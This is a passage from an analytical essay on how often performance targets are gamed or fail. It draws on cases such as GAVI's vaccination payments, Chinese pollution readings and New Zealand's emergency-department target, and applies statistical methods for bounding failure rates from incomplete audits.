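If *r* is the reported gain divided by the gain in the surveys, the share of the reported gain that the surveys do not confirm is

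unconfirmed share = 1 − 1/*r*

A country that reports double the surveyed gain therefore has an unconfirmed share of 50 per cent, which is the threshold for a cancelled gain. One that reports four times the surveyed gain has an unconfirmed share of 75 per cent, a much stricter threshold that only the most extreme cases would meet.

The failure rate depends on how large an excess counts as serious. If any excess counts, the rate is about two thirds, the share of countries that over-reported according to elEconomista, a Spanish financial newspaper. Requiring a doubling or a quadrupling can only lower that rate or leave it unchanged. The same article lists six countries where the gap was especially wide: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Guinea, Liberia, Mali, Niger and Pakistan. If only those count as serious failures, the rate is six of the 51 countries, or 12 per cent.

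A doubling is an awkward threshold here. The countries that over-reported must together have claimed at least 1.9 times the gain measured in the surveys, because the other countries can only have lowered the overall ratio. The typical excess, weighted by the number of children, was therefore near or above the threshold, and modest survey errors could move countries from one side to the other.

For the scheme as a whole, the surveys fail to confirm about 47 per cent of the reported gain, just short of a serious failure. But Center for Global Development's *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008) argues that household surveys may often underestimate coverage, because mothers do not always remember correctly. If every survey missed a tenth of vaccinations, the true gain would be about 8.2 million children and the unconfirmed share would fall to 41 per cent.

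The excess may not have been gaming. Lim told reporters that nobody knew exactly why the figures differed so much, and that some countries had reported too few children, which a ministry seeking more money would be unlikely to do on purpose. Since 1999 official figures for the whole world had risen by 9 per cent and survey figures by 4.9 per cent, but the world total includes the countries in the scheme, so this comparison cannot show whether the payments caused the over-reporting. Testing that would require comparing the change in over-reporting with the change in similar countries that GAVI did not pay.

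GAVI replied that an independent evaluation had confirmed in 2007 that the scheme was helping to raise immunisation rates, and it suspended further payments while experts reviewed the data. The surveys do suggest that immunisation improved, although some of the 7.4 million children would presumably have received the vaccine without the scheme. Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring* (2008) warns against treating the findings as a case against paying for results. That seems right, because a scheme can pay nearly twice what it should and still protect millions of children.

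### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

In 2000 China began publishing a daily air pollution index for its major cities, based on readings the cities reported themselves, and used it to judge their local governments. A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue sky day". Chen, Jin and colleagues explain in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data* that from 2003 a city needed at least 80 per cent blue-sky days in a year to qualify as a national model city for environmental protection, and from 2007 it needed 85 per cent.

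Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested the daily figures for PM10 (inhalable particles) between 2001 and 2010. They looked for a break at the blue-sky limit, with suspiciously many days just below it and too few just above it. About half of the cities had such a break. The suspicious reports tended to fall on days when they were hardest to detect.

A city could conceivably produce a break honestly by closing factories whenever pollution approached the limit, but pollution also depends on the weather, so it would be hard to stop just short of a precise value repeatedly. The larger problem is that a break shows some readings were probably false, but not how many. In ten years of daily records, a fairly small number of altered days could produce a clear break. A city that lowered every reading by a fifth, however, would shift the whole curve and might leave no break, so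 the half of cities that passed the test were not necessarily honest.

Greenstone, He and colleagues could test for altered data because China later installed automatic pollution monitors, which made it much harder for local officials to change the readings. According to the American Economic Association, the researchers collected the exact dates of the switch in 123 cities and compared reported pollution before and after. Reported levels rose, but satellite measurements showed no change in air quality. Under-reporting was more likely in cities with high pollution and less likely in cities with larger economies.

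False pollution data can harm people directly. After more accurate figures appeared, online searches for face masks tripled and searches for air filters rose by 20 per cent, which suggests that residents had been taking too few precautions. Whether the target did net harm also depends on how much pollution there would have been without it.

### Job training and average gains

The checks described so far look for false or exaggerated figures. Courty and Marschke instead asked whether gaming affected the work itself. They studied job-training centres in the United States that a federal programme rewarded for their trainees' results. Centres had some freedom over when to record a trainee as having finished, so they could report good results when these would earn an award and delay bad ones until they would do less damage.

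*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that the gaming harmed the programme's true goal. This is a stronger finding than misreporting, but it does not establish net harm in the sense used here, because the awards may also have encouraged staff to train people better, and that benefit could offset the harm from gaming.

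In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose a test close to Goodhart's own claim. They compare the correlation between the measure and the goal before and after the measure is rewarded. If people begin to game the measure, the correlation should fall. For example, suppose the correlation between centres' job-placement rates and their effect on trainees' later earnings is 0.6, and drops to 0.3 once placements earn awards. The placement rate would then be a worse guide to the goal, but still of some use. Courty and Marschke found evidence consistent with a fall in the correlation.

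Their test does not show what share of centres gamed the target, because a correlation describes the whole group. It also requires figures from before the reward existed, which many programmes lack because they begin measuring something only when they start to pay for it.

Gaming sometimes does little damage. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied job-placement contracts as they moved from partial to full payment by results. Providers selected clients who were easier to place (cream skimming) and gamed the contracts in other ways, but this had little effect on the programme's outcomes. Full payment by results seems to have put more of the readily employable clients into jobs, though those jobs did not last longer. This scheme and the American one both count as failures if any gaming is enough, but neither study shows net harm.

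All of these studies set out to find problems, so a fair count also has to include the benefits of targets. *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations* (Gerrish, 2016) is a meta-analysis, which combines the numerical results of many studies. It found that systems that set measures for public bodies and use them to manage performance have a small but positive average effect. *Does Performance-Related-Pay work?* (George and van der Wal) found the same for pay linked to performance, using 48 results from 13 studies. *Performance Management and Public Service Improvement*, the Wales Centre for Public Policy's review of international research, also concludes that performance management can improve services and has a positive effect on outcomes for the people who use them.

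An average gain can't be converted into a success rate. An average gain of 2 points could mean that every programme improved results by 2 points, or that 80 per cent improved them by 5 points and 20 per cent made them 10 points worse. The average may also be too high if some of the studies judged a programme by the measure it rewarded, since gaming would then look like improvement. Even so, a positive average is evidence against the view that most targets do substantial harm, unless inflated measures or a few very large successes account for it.

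### Which rates can be compared

The table brings together the rates from these programmes.

| Cases counted | Property counted | Rate | Grade of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago classes, for one subject test | Altered answers | 1.1–2.1% | Misreporting |
| Chicago classes, for a year | Altered answers on at least one of four tests | 3.4–5.6% | Misreporting |
| New York exam papers | Score raised to a pass | 5.7% | Misreporting |
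| New York papers that would have just failed | Score raised to a pass | 43.9% | Misreporting |
| New York schools | Some scores raised to a pass | Nearly 100% | Misreporting |
| US states, over two years | At least one confirmed case of cheating | 65% | Misreporting |
| Chinese cities, over ten years | Break in readings at the limit | About 50% | Probable misreporting |
| Countries paid per child | Reported gain larger than surveyed gain | About 67% | Excess reporting; gaming not established |
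| Countries paid per child | Especially wide gap | 12% | Large excess; gaming not established |
| US job-training centres | Weaker link between measure and goal | No rate | Measure tracks the goal less well |

The rows for New York schools and Chinese cities are the easiest to compare. Both count organisations, include misreporting of any size, and rely on a break in the figures at a limit. The finding that a third of English ambulance trusts altered response times can be grouped with them. Across the three studies, the share of organisations that misreported ranges from a third to nearly all, but none of the studies counts how many misreported enough for it to be a serious failure. Part of the spread may come from differences in the amount of data, because a break is easier to see in a longer record.

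We can also compare Chicago with New York if we convert Chicago's rate of cheating teachers into a rate of false papers. Even if every cheating teacher in Chicago had altered every pupil's paper, no more than about 2 per cent of the papers for a given test would have been false, against 5.7 per cent in New York. The true difference may be smaller, because the Chicago method misses a lot of moderate cheating, while the New York method picks up even small changes that lift a paper over the pass mark.

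The figures for American states and for countries paid per child are almost the same only by coincidence. A state counts if officials confirmed at least one case anywhere within it, while a country counts only if its national total exceeds the survey figures. Because the criteria differ, an average of the column would be meaningless, and it would also count New York three times.

Only the immunisation surveys and the Chicago retests check a reported gain against an independent measure, so only they could show a serious failure in the sense of a cancelled gain. The surveys did not confirm 47 per cent of the immunisation scheme's gain. In the Chicago retests, 56 per cent of the reading gain disappeared, but that figure covers only the few dozen classes that Jacob and Levitt already most suspected of cheating.

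## Which targets belong in the reference class

The rates found so far run from about 1 per cent to nearly 100, so anyone predicting how a new target will turn out has to decide which of them apply. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach pointed out in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) that a single case belongs to many classes and that the same event can have a different frequency in each. Smokers and marathon runners, for example, have very different death rates, and one person can be both. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

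That advice is often hard to follow. A class shrinks with every detail we add, and the narrowest class contains only the case itself, which has no track record. Two classes can also overlap without one being narrower than the other. Reichenbach thought that if we had death rates for smokers and for marathon runners but not for smokers who run marathons, we could draw no conclusion until somebody collected figures on the overlap. Ideally, we would find a class in which every subgroup had the same rate, so that further details made no difference. But *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that no finite set of data could confirm this, because the rates would have to match under every possible way of dividing the cases.

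Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem also affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency, since they still have to decide which facts to base the belief on. He answers that a probability is always conditional on some description of the case, so there is no single true figure. Likewise, "the chance that this target fails" is incomplete until we add "given that it is a health target" or "given that hospitals record their own results". Hájek concedes that this does not settle which description should guide our decisions.

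### One hospital target in five classes

Suppose a health ministry tells hospitals to give 95 per cent of patients a scan within six weeks of referral. Hospitals record the waits themselves, and chief executives who miss the target may lose their jobs. An official who wants to know beforehand how likely the target is to fail seriously could place it in any of these classes.

| Class | Evidence | What it suggests |
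|---|---|---|
| All public targets | Meta-analyses of performance management and performance pay | A small average benefit, but no failure rate |
| Health care targets | Reviews of pay for performance; the four-hour target | Serious gaming rarely shown, but rarely looked for |
| Self-reported targets | English waiting lists and ambulances, Chinese pollution readings, New York exams | Some misreporting at anything from 7 per cent of organisations to nearly all |
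| High-stakes targets | Chicago's school sanctions; English star ratings | Somewhat more cheating, but also large reported improvements |
| Self-recorded hospital waits with jobs at stake | English waiting-time targets, with a close relative in New Zealand | Some gaming in each country, alongside real benefits |

An official would be fairly relaxed after reading only the first row but would expect trouble after reading only the third. The self-reported and high-stakes classes overlap, but neither contains the other, and Reichenbach thought we should collect more data in that situation. The first row also gives an average effect, whereas the third gives a share of organisations. No row gives the share of programmes that fail seriously, which is the figure the official wants.

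The New Zealand case closely resembles the ministry's plan. From 2009 the country's 20 district health boards had to admit, discharge or transfer 95 per cent of emergency patients within six hours. Staff recorded the times, nobody audited them independently, and the health ministry published the results quarterly. The sanctions were milder than in England and consisted mainly of informal pressure from the minister on chief executives. In *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (2019), Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues studied four hospitals that together handled more than a quarter of the country's emergency visits.

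They first looked at patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes. About one in ten of these should have stayed exactly 360 minutes, the last minute that met the target, but at one hospital the share peaked at 24 per cent. They also compared the share of admitted patients who left in the last 15 minutes before the deadline with the average share for the 15-minute periods on either side. By 2012 the share was above that average by about 4 percentage points at three hospitals and by more than 8 at the other. In interviews, staff at all four hospitals described recording patients as having left when the patients were still in the department.

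One hospital sent GP-referred patients straight to a short-stay unit but counted them as emergency visits. In 2012, 24 per cent of its recorded emergency patients had stayed less than 15 minutes. Tenbensel and colleagues believe that this made the target significantly easier to meet, but the effect on the reported figure seems to have been small. At the end of that year, the hospital reported 97.8 per cent of patients within six hours. Without the patients who stayed less than 15 minutes, the figure would have been 97.1 per cent (73.8 out of 76), still comfortably above the target.

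All four hospitals gamed the target, but this does not mean that it failed seriously. Tenbensel and colleagues report clear benefits to patients in the first 18 months, before the gaming intensified. They had chosen mostly large urban hospitals, where crowding was more likely, so four out of four is not an estimate of the national rate of gaming. The narrowest useful class for the scan target contains a handful of programmes in two health services, and nobody has established a serious failure in any of them.

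### Features that move the rate

Instead of choosing one class, we could ask which features of a target make failure more likely. Five seem plausible: how high the stakes are, who records the data, whether there is a sharp threshold, whether anyone independent audits the results, and how much of the goal the measure covers.

Higher stakes give people more reason both to cheat and to do the work. Chicago's sanctions slightly increased cheating in low-achieving classes. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, and Bevan and Hood treat them as a natural comparison for England. In March 2003, hospitals in England reported that almost nobody had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 10 per cent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. If higher stakes increase both gaming and genuine improvement, they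 could make serious failure either more or less common. Suppose that under low stakes a service improves by 3 points and falsely reports another 2, so that 40 per cent of its reported gain is false. If high stakes raise those figures to 12 and 4, the amount of gaming doubles, but the false share of the reported gain falls to 25 per cent.

The evidence on who records the data is stronger, because in two programmes the recorder changed while the organisations stayed the same. New York's exam manipulation disappeared when teachers from other schools took over the marking, and reported pollution in Chinese cities rose when automatic monitors replaced readings that local officials could alter.

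Anyone just short of a sharp threshold can gain a lot from a small falsification. In New Zealand, hospitals gamed more as they got closer to the target, although Tenbensel and colleagues had expected the worst performers to game most. A threshold also gives those above it no reason to improve further. Bevan and Hood think English ambulance services aimed to reach 75 per cent of urgent calls in time and no more, and they mention strong allegations that some moved depots from the countryside to towns to meet the target. Setting each organisation's target according to its own past results avoids a common threshold but discourages large improvements. Soviet factory managers knew well that if they beat this year's plan by a wide margin, they would get a harder plan next year, so it was wiser to beat it only slightly.

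Thresholds may look worse than they are, however, because they make gaming easier to find. Anyone with the data can see a spike at six hours. The immunisation scheme that paid $20 a child had no threshold, and only household surveys revealed that its official figures were far too high.

Independent audit should lower the true rate by deterring gaming, but it raises the recorded rate by uncovering gaming that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Audited programmes can therefore look worse than unaudited ones even if they are more honest. The auditor also must not gain from good results. In the Soviet system, the bodies that supervised factories wanted the same figures to look good, and Bevan and Hood report that they connived at gaming or even encouraged it. Bevan and Hood recommend keeping some uncertainty about how and when inspectors will check, much as drivers know where a speed camera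 is but not whether it is switched on.

Tenbensel and colleagues are confident that gaming was inevitable in New Zealand because nobody verified the times independently. That is plausible, but their study cannot confirm it, because none of the four hospitals had an independent audit. The hospitals differed mainly in how senior managers behaved. The hospital where managers pushed less hard and some clinicians refused to falsify times had less gaming, and it missed the target.

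### Why unmeasured work matters

The remaining feature, how much of the goal the measure covers, has the best-developed theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. A teacher divides the working day between basic skills, which the test measures, and things like curiosity and creative thinking, which it does not. The school pays

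wage = *β* + *α* × *x*

where *β* is a fixed salary, *x* is the measured result and *α* is the bonus for each point of it. The result depends on the teacher's effort on basic skills, plus luck.

The simplest version of the model assumes that an hour of either kind of teaching is equally tiring, and that people enjoy working up to a point, say eight hours a day. On a fixed salary, the teacher works eight hours and is happy to divide them however the school asks. Once there is a bonus for basic skills, however small, the teacher moves every hour to basic skills, because an hour on creative thinking earns nothing extra. A larger bonus only makes the teacher work longer on the measured task.

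Whether this is a disaster depends on how much the neglected work matters. If pupils need both kinds of teaching, we might value a day by multiplying the hours spent on one by the hours spent on the other. On a fixed salary, four hours of each are worth 16. With a bonus, ten hours of basic skills and none of creative thinking are worth nothing, even though the teacher is working harder and test scores have gone up. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is vital in this sense, the best contract has no bonus, even if the measure of the other task is perfectly accurate.

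Real workers rarely abandon unmeasured tasks completely, and a more general version of the model allows for this. Let *M* be the value of an extra hour of measured work, *U* the value of an extra hour of unmeasured work, and *d* the hours of unmeasured work lost for each hour added to measured work. The best bonus is positive only if

*M* − *d* × *U* > 0

Suppose *M* is 10 and *U* is 20. If each extra hour of measured work displaces 0.3 hours of unmeasured work, the net value is 10 − 6 = 4, and a bonus is worthwhile. If it displaces 0.6 hours, the net value is −2, and the bonus does harm. If the two kinds of work help each other, *d* is negative. At *d* = −0.3, the net value is 16, so rewarding the measured work brings more benefit than *M* alone would suggest.

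The English eye clinic that cancelled follow-up appointments to see new patients is close to the worst case. New and returning patients needed the same appointments, so *d* was close to 1, and a follow-up could save a patient's sight. The harm from the imaginary scan target depends on what else the radiologists would be doing and whether they would read quicker scans less carefully.

Bevan and Hood conclude from the model that results will be significantly distorted whether there are a few good indicators or many poor ones. This is too strong, because the model also covers tasks where rewarding one improves both. We can use the model to identify which targets to worry about, but not to estimate how many there are.

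The model also treats effort as something people use up from day to day. *Effort as Investment* (Friedman and Kelman, 2007) suggests that organisations can respond to incentives by investing in skills or better ways of working. Results should then improve before and after a temporary incentive as well as during it, because the investment has to come first and does not vanish when the incentive ends. Friedman and Kelman found this pattern in British hospitals given a series of limited-time incentives, and little sign that the hospitals neglected unrewarded aspects of quality.

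This helps explain when dysfunction should appear, a question Kelman and Friedman raised after finding none in England's 155 hospital trusts. A hospital with the time and money to reorganise can reach a target without taking much from other work, but one that must improve by next month can only move staff or alter records. The New Zealand hospitals fit this only partly. The one that spent least on the target, $6.44 per emergency visit, had the largest spike before the deadline. But the one that spent most, $32.32, also gamed heavily, because its new short-stay unit gave staff somewhere to send patients about to miss the deadline.

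### How the studied targets were chosen

Even a well-chosen class can mislead if the targets that researchers have studied differ from the rest of it.

People tend to set targets where measurement is easy. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers rarely pay by the piece, and that those who do often check quality carefully. Contracts for commercial buildings commonly reward finishing on time, but contracts for home improvements rarely do. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is because a homeowner finds it harder to specify and monitor good work. If employers avoid incentives where they would backfire, existing targets fail less often than targets on goals chosen at random would. An estimate based on existing targets would then be too optimistic for goals that are harder to measure, or for AI systems, though this selection would not bias it for existing targets.

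Governments may choose targets less carefully than manufacturers do, because a minister under pressure over a health service has to target something. Waiting times are easier to measure than the quality of treatment. After a scandal over children's heart surgery in Bristol, the government promised to publish reliable death rates for heart surgery by 2004, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Bevan and Hood report that it failed to do so because the data were too hard to collect. A target is more likely to fail when it covers only a small, easily measured part of the goal.

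Leaving out abandoned schemes biases the rate downwards if governments tend to drop failures before anyone evaluates them. Suppose 30 of 100 schemes fail seriously, and governments drop half of the failures but only a tenth of the others. Researchers who study the surviving schemes will find 15 failures among 78, a rate of 19 per cent instead of 30. But not every abandoned scheme is a failure. New Zealand, for example, stopped publishing its emergency results in 2017 after a change of government.

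The timing of a study can have a similar effect. In New Zealand the benefits came early and gaming grew later, so an evaluation in 2010 would have been more favourable than one in 2012. Since evaluators often study a scheme in its first years, they may miss gaming that develops later.

Scandals bias the estimated rate upwards because they draw auditors to the targets that failed. If 10 of 100 targets fail seriously and auditors investigate 8 of those but only 18 of the other 90, they will find failure in 8 of 26 investigations, or 31 per cent. Something like this probably happened with English waiting lists, where five of the nine known cases of improper adjustment came to light only after pressure from outsiders. In a commentary on the New Zealand study, Lines writes that observers have long found gaming "both endemic and endlessly creative". They could have that impression because gaming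 is common or because it is well reported.

Scandals do not always lead to audits, though, since a government may prefer not to investigate. We don't know how large any of these biases are, so we cannot assume that the upward and downward ones cancel out.

### One rate or several

Because these features seem to matter so much, we could estimate a separate rate for each kind of target instead of an overall rate. Separate rates would be more useful to the official with the scan target, who already knows that hospitals will record their own waits. They would also show what to change in a target's design, which an overall rate of 20 per cent would not. If 30 per cent of targets failed without outside recording and 10 per cent failed with it, that would be a strong argument for paying someone else to keep the records, provided the two groups were otherwise alike.

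There is far too little evidence to calculate such rates. If each of the five features is either present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Estimating a rate to within 10 percentage points can take nearly 100 programmes, so covering every combination could require about 3,000, each with an independent check on its results. Researchers have checked perhaps a dozen. We would need fewer if each feature raised or lowered the rate by a fixed amount regardless of the others, but that is hard to believe, because self-recording probably matters much less when nobody's job depends on the figures.

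The features also tend to occur together. England's star ratings combined high stakes, self-reported data, sharp thresholds and little audit, so comparing them with a scheme that had none of these features would not show which one mattered. Changes within a single programme, such as New York's replacement of its markers, are more informative, but they show the effect of one feature in one place.

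The data are therefore too thin to support precise conditional rates, but we can still use the features. We have reasonable evidence that self-recording increases misreporting, and good theoretical reasons to worry when valuable unmeasured work competes for the same time. Both are reasons to expect more gaming of the scan target than of a typical public target. The official could act on the first without estimating a rate, by having someone outside the hospitals record the waits. An overall rate is still a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing about a target's design, as long as its range is wide enough to reflect how much the classes differ.

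## Calculating a range from incomplete evidence

The width of the range depends mostly on the untested cases. A safe first step is to assume nothing about them and calculate the lowest and highest failure rates that the evidence allows.

### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose there are *n* cases, and researchers tested *m* of them and found *j* failures. If every untested case was fine, there were only *j* failures. If every untested case failed, there were *j* plus the *n* − *m* untested ones. The share that failed therefore lies between

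*j*/*n* and (*j* + *n* − *m*)/*n*

If researchers test 40 of 100 schemes and find 6 failures, the true failure rate is between 6 and 66 per cent. The range is 60 points wide because 60 per cent of the schemes were not tested. The test results can move the range up or down, but only more testing can narrow it. To get a range 20 points wide, researchers would have to test 80 of the schemes.

Only three of the 128 studies of pay for performance in Van Herck and colleagues' *Systematic review* measured gaming. If none of the three found a serious failure, the rate among the 128 is between 0 and 98 per cent (125/128), which rules out almost nothing. In Petersen and colleagues' review, four of 17 studies reported unintended effects. If we treat the other 13 as untested, the range is 24 to 100 per cent. The upper limit is 100 because every study that then counts as a test found an unintended effect.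 If all 13 had looked for unintended effects and found none, the rate would be 24 per cent, so the result depends on why those studies reported none. These figures cover unintended effects of any size, so the minimum rate of serious failure could be zero.

Statisticians call this situation partial identification. As Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014) explain in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, it arises when even unlimited data of the available kind would narrow a quantity only to a set of values. Another thousand evaluations that ignored gaming would leave the upper limit for pay for performance near 100 per cent.

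We can get a narrower range by assuming that the tested cases are a random sample. Three clean results then allow a true rate of up to 63 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because (1 − 0.63)³ is about 5 per cent. The assumption alone lowers the upper limit from 98 to 63 per cent. The limit would be 26 per cent with ten clean results and 10 per cent with thirty.

The assumption of random selection is doubtful, because researchers tend to study schemes that have good data or have aroused suspicion. Finding nothing wrong in three schemes would be more reassuring if they had aroused suspicion than if they had been chosen at random, and less reassuring if they had unusually careful records.

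### Correcting for what an audit misses

These calculations also assume that every test gives the right answer, but an audit can miss a real failure or flag an honest organisation. An audit's sensitivity, or detection rate, is the share of real failures it finds. Its specificity is the share of clean cases it clears.

The observed rate is a mixture of real failures that the audit caught and clean cases that it wrongly flagged:

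observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3 per cent, had a positive rapid test for HIV. In an earlier study that compared the rapid test with a more reliable one, the rapid test detected 208 of 221 infected women (a sensitivity of 94.1 per cent) and cleared 31 of 32 uninfected women (a specificity of 96.9 per cent). Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated rate from 5.3 to 2.4 per cent.

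That large correction comes almost entirely from one false alarm among 32 women. If all 32 had tested negative, the corrected rate would have been nearly 6 per cent. When a condition is rare, most people tested don't have it, so even a low false alarm rate can produce as many positive results as the condition itself. The standard error of the corrected estimate is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

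The English spot checks of waiting lists found deliberate misreporting at 7.3 per cent of trusts. If the auditors caught a third of the misreporting trusts and never accused an honest one, the true rate is 0.073 ÷ 0.333, or 22 per cent. If they caught a third but also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest trusts, the true rate is only 8 per cent. Among 1,000 trusts, 81 would then be misreporting, and the auditors would flag 27 of them and 46 of the 919 honest ones, or 73 in all.

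A modest rate of false alarms cancels nearly the whole correction for missed cases, which get most of the attention in arguments about gaming. The spot checks produced only three positive findings, and a former chief executive disputed one. If that finding was wrong, the observed rate falls from 3 in 41 (7.3 per cent) to 2 in 41, and the corrected rate falls to 15 per cent, still assuming that the auditors caught a third of offenders. Chance widens the range further, since dividing the 95 per cent interval around the 7.3 per cent by a third gives 8 to 58 per cent.

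Some combinations are impossible. If the auditors had wrongly flagged 10 per cent of honest trusts, they should have reported at least 10 per cent of all trusts. They reported fewer, so the formula returns a negative rate. Edwards and colleagues recommend discarding such combinations, which at least narrows the choice when nobody has measured an audit's accuracy, as is usually the case. Jacob and Levitt, who measured theirs in Chicago, are an exception.

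### Undetected fraud after Arthur Andersen

The figure of a third was an assumption in the waiting-list example, but for corporate fraud it is an estimate. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) made this estimate using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. After the scandal at Enron, an Andersen client, the firm's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to uncover any old fraud. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched these companies for the next scandal.

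The method needs two assumptions. Before the collapse, fraud must have been as common among Andersen's clients as elsewhere. Afterwards, the extra scrutiny must have exposed all of it. The rate of exposed fraud among former Andersen clients is then the true rate, and the rate elsewhere is the true rate multiplied by the normal detection rate. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown true rate:

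detection rate = exposed fraud at other companies ÷ exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. These frauds began before anyone expected the scrutiny, so it could not have deterred them. For frauds that auditors helped to expose, the published ratio implies 7 cases among the former Andersen clients (2.0 per cent) and 14 among the others (0.6 per cent). Dividing the second rate by the first gives a detection rate of 29 per cent.

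The detection rate was higher for other kinds of misconduct, at 34 per cent for restatements (in which a company corrects its published accounts), 47 per cent for securities fraud lawsuits, and 52 per cent for enforcement actions by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Dyck and colleagues preferred to use restatements and frauds exposed by auditors, because new auditors were well placed to find both. The combined detection rate for these two was 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 24 to 45.

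In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives a true rate of 10 per cent, with an interval from 7 to 14.

The assumption that Andersen's clients were ordinary holds up fairly well. On eight measures of detected or likely fraud in 1998–2000, they were never significantly worse than other companies. From 2004 to 2006, when the special attention should have faded, the two groups' rates of exposed fraud were again not significantly different.

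The estimate assumes that scrutiny exposed every fraud, which is almost certainly false and makes the estimate too low. If scrutiny exposed only 80 per cent of the frauds, the normal detection rate would be 27 per cent instead of 33, and the true rate of fraud about 13 per cent instead of 10. Companies that had never used Andersen also attracted more attention than usual after Enron, which biases the estimate downward too. Dyck and colleagues therefore call 10 per cent a lower bound.

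### Why 10 per cent may not be a lower bound

The figure is a lower bound only if it includes no false positives. All of the cases are allegations that the companies settled before a verdict, so no court established intent. *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, 2017) describes a check of four databases that researchers commonly use to identify misconduct. Depending on the database, between 2.6 and 42.6 per cent of the events were related to fraud, judged by whether regulators brought fraud charges. *Measuring Accounting Fraud and Irregularities Using Public and Private Enforcement* (Yust) reports that many restatements are false positives, including some that a widely used database labels fraudulent.

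Dyck and colleagues removed clerical errors from the restatements, and their 10 per cent refers to lawsuits that settle for at least $3 million. This should reduce false alarms, since Yust and his co-authors found that settled lawsuits had significantly more merit than dismissed ones. But the estimate is very sensitive to the remaining false alarms. With the detection rate held at 33 per cent, wrongly accusing 1 per cent of honest companies would lower the estimated true rate from 10 to 7 per cent, and wrongly accusing 2 per cent would lower it to about 4.5 per cent.

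The detection rate for frauds exposed by auditors also depends on very few cases. Leaving out communications and transport companies raises it from 29 to 59 per cent, because that industry seems to account for four of the seven cases among Andersen's former clients. The same exclusion raises the rate for restatements only from 34 to 36 per cent. There are 168 restatements and 21 frauds exposed by auditors, so restatements largely determine the combined rate of 33 per cent.

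The combined detection rate of 33 per cent may be wrong for securities fraud, which had its own rate of 47 per cent. Using that rate lowers the estimate to 7.2 per cent. Dyck and colleagues argue that 47 per cent is too high because some of these lawsuits concern matters that a new auditor would hardly notice. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for failing to disclose that it was fixing prices with a rival. The argument is reasonable, but it means that the headline figure applies a detection rate for one kind of misconduct to another.

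The estimate has also changed over the years. In an earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) concluded that a quarter of frauds came to light and that one large company in seven was committing fraud. The abstract of a 2021 version of *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* put that share at 11 per cent. The differences between methods are much larger. Hahn and colleagues had no natural experiment, so they stated their assumptions about detection and varied them to see how much the estimate changed. Dyck and colleagues cite a later version of that work as estimating that 15 per cent of companies commit the kind of misconduct the SEC investigates. They also cite a model by Zakolyukina in which 73 per cent of chief executives manipulate their accounts and only 6 per cent of the manipulation comes to light, though the model covers much milder offences.

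The one-third figure is not a reliable guide to hospitals or schools, because auditors who visit a trust to inspect its waiting list may catch far more than a third of offenders. The method transfers more easily. In England, 3 per cent of trusts were known to have adjusted their waiting lists before spot checks put the rate at 7.3 per cent. If the visits exposed everything, ordinary scrutiny had been catching about 41 per cent of offenders (3 ÷ 7.3). But the 7.3 per cent is based on only three cases, so ordinary scrutiny could have been catching as few as 15 per cent of offenders, or all of them. Some trusts may also have stopped misreporting between the scandal and the auditors' visits, which did not happen with the frauds at Andersen's clients.

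### Why a single average misleads

Pooling this many weak estimates may not cancel out their errors. Van Herck and colleagues declined to pool the pay for performance studies because the studies differed too much from one another, and Eijkenaar and colleagues declined for the same reason.

Pooling would mislead even if every study counted the same kind of failure in the same unit. Suppose 6 of the 300 organisations in one programme misreport (2 per cent), and 12 of the 20 in another do (60 per cent). The pooled rate is 18 out of 320, or 5.6 per cent, while the average of the two programmes' rates is 31 per cent. Neither figure describes either programme, and someone planning a third has no reason to expect a rate near 5.6 or 31 per cent.

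The usual margin of error makes this worse. The 95 per cent interval for 18 out of 320 runs from about 4 to 9 per cent, which looks precise but excludes both programmes' rates, 2 and 60 per cent. Adding more organisations would narrow the interval without reducing the difference between the programmes. A range for a new programme has to cover the spread between programmes, and researchers have checked too few programmes to measure that spread well.

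### Three separate ranges

The evidence supports rough ranges for three claims. These ranges interpret the record as a whole and are not stated in any study, so someone who weighed the evidence differently could defend other limits.

| Claim | Range | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Some gaming occurs somewhere in the programme | 90–100% of programmes | High-stakes national programmes with hundreds of organisations |
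| A given organisation misreports | 5–50% of organisations | High stakes, self-recorded results and little independent audit |
| The programme does net harm | 0–40% of programmes | Programmes like the few that researchers have tested for harm |

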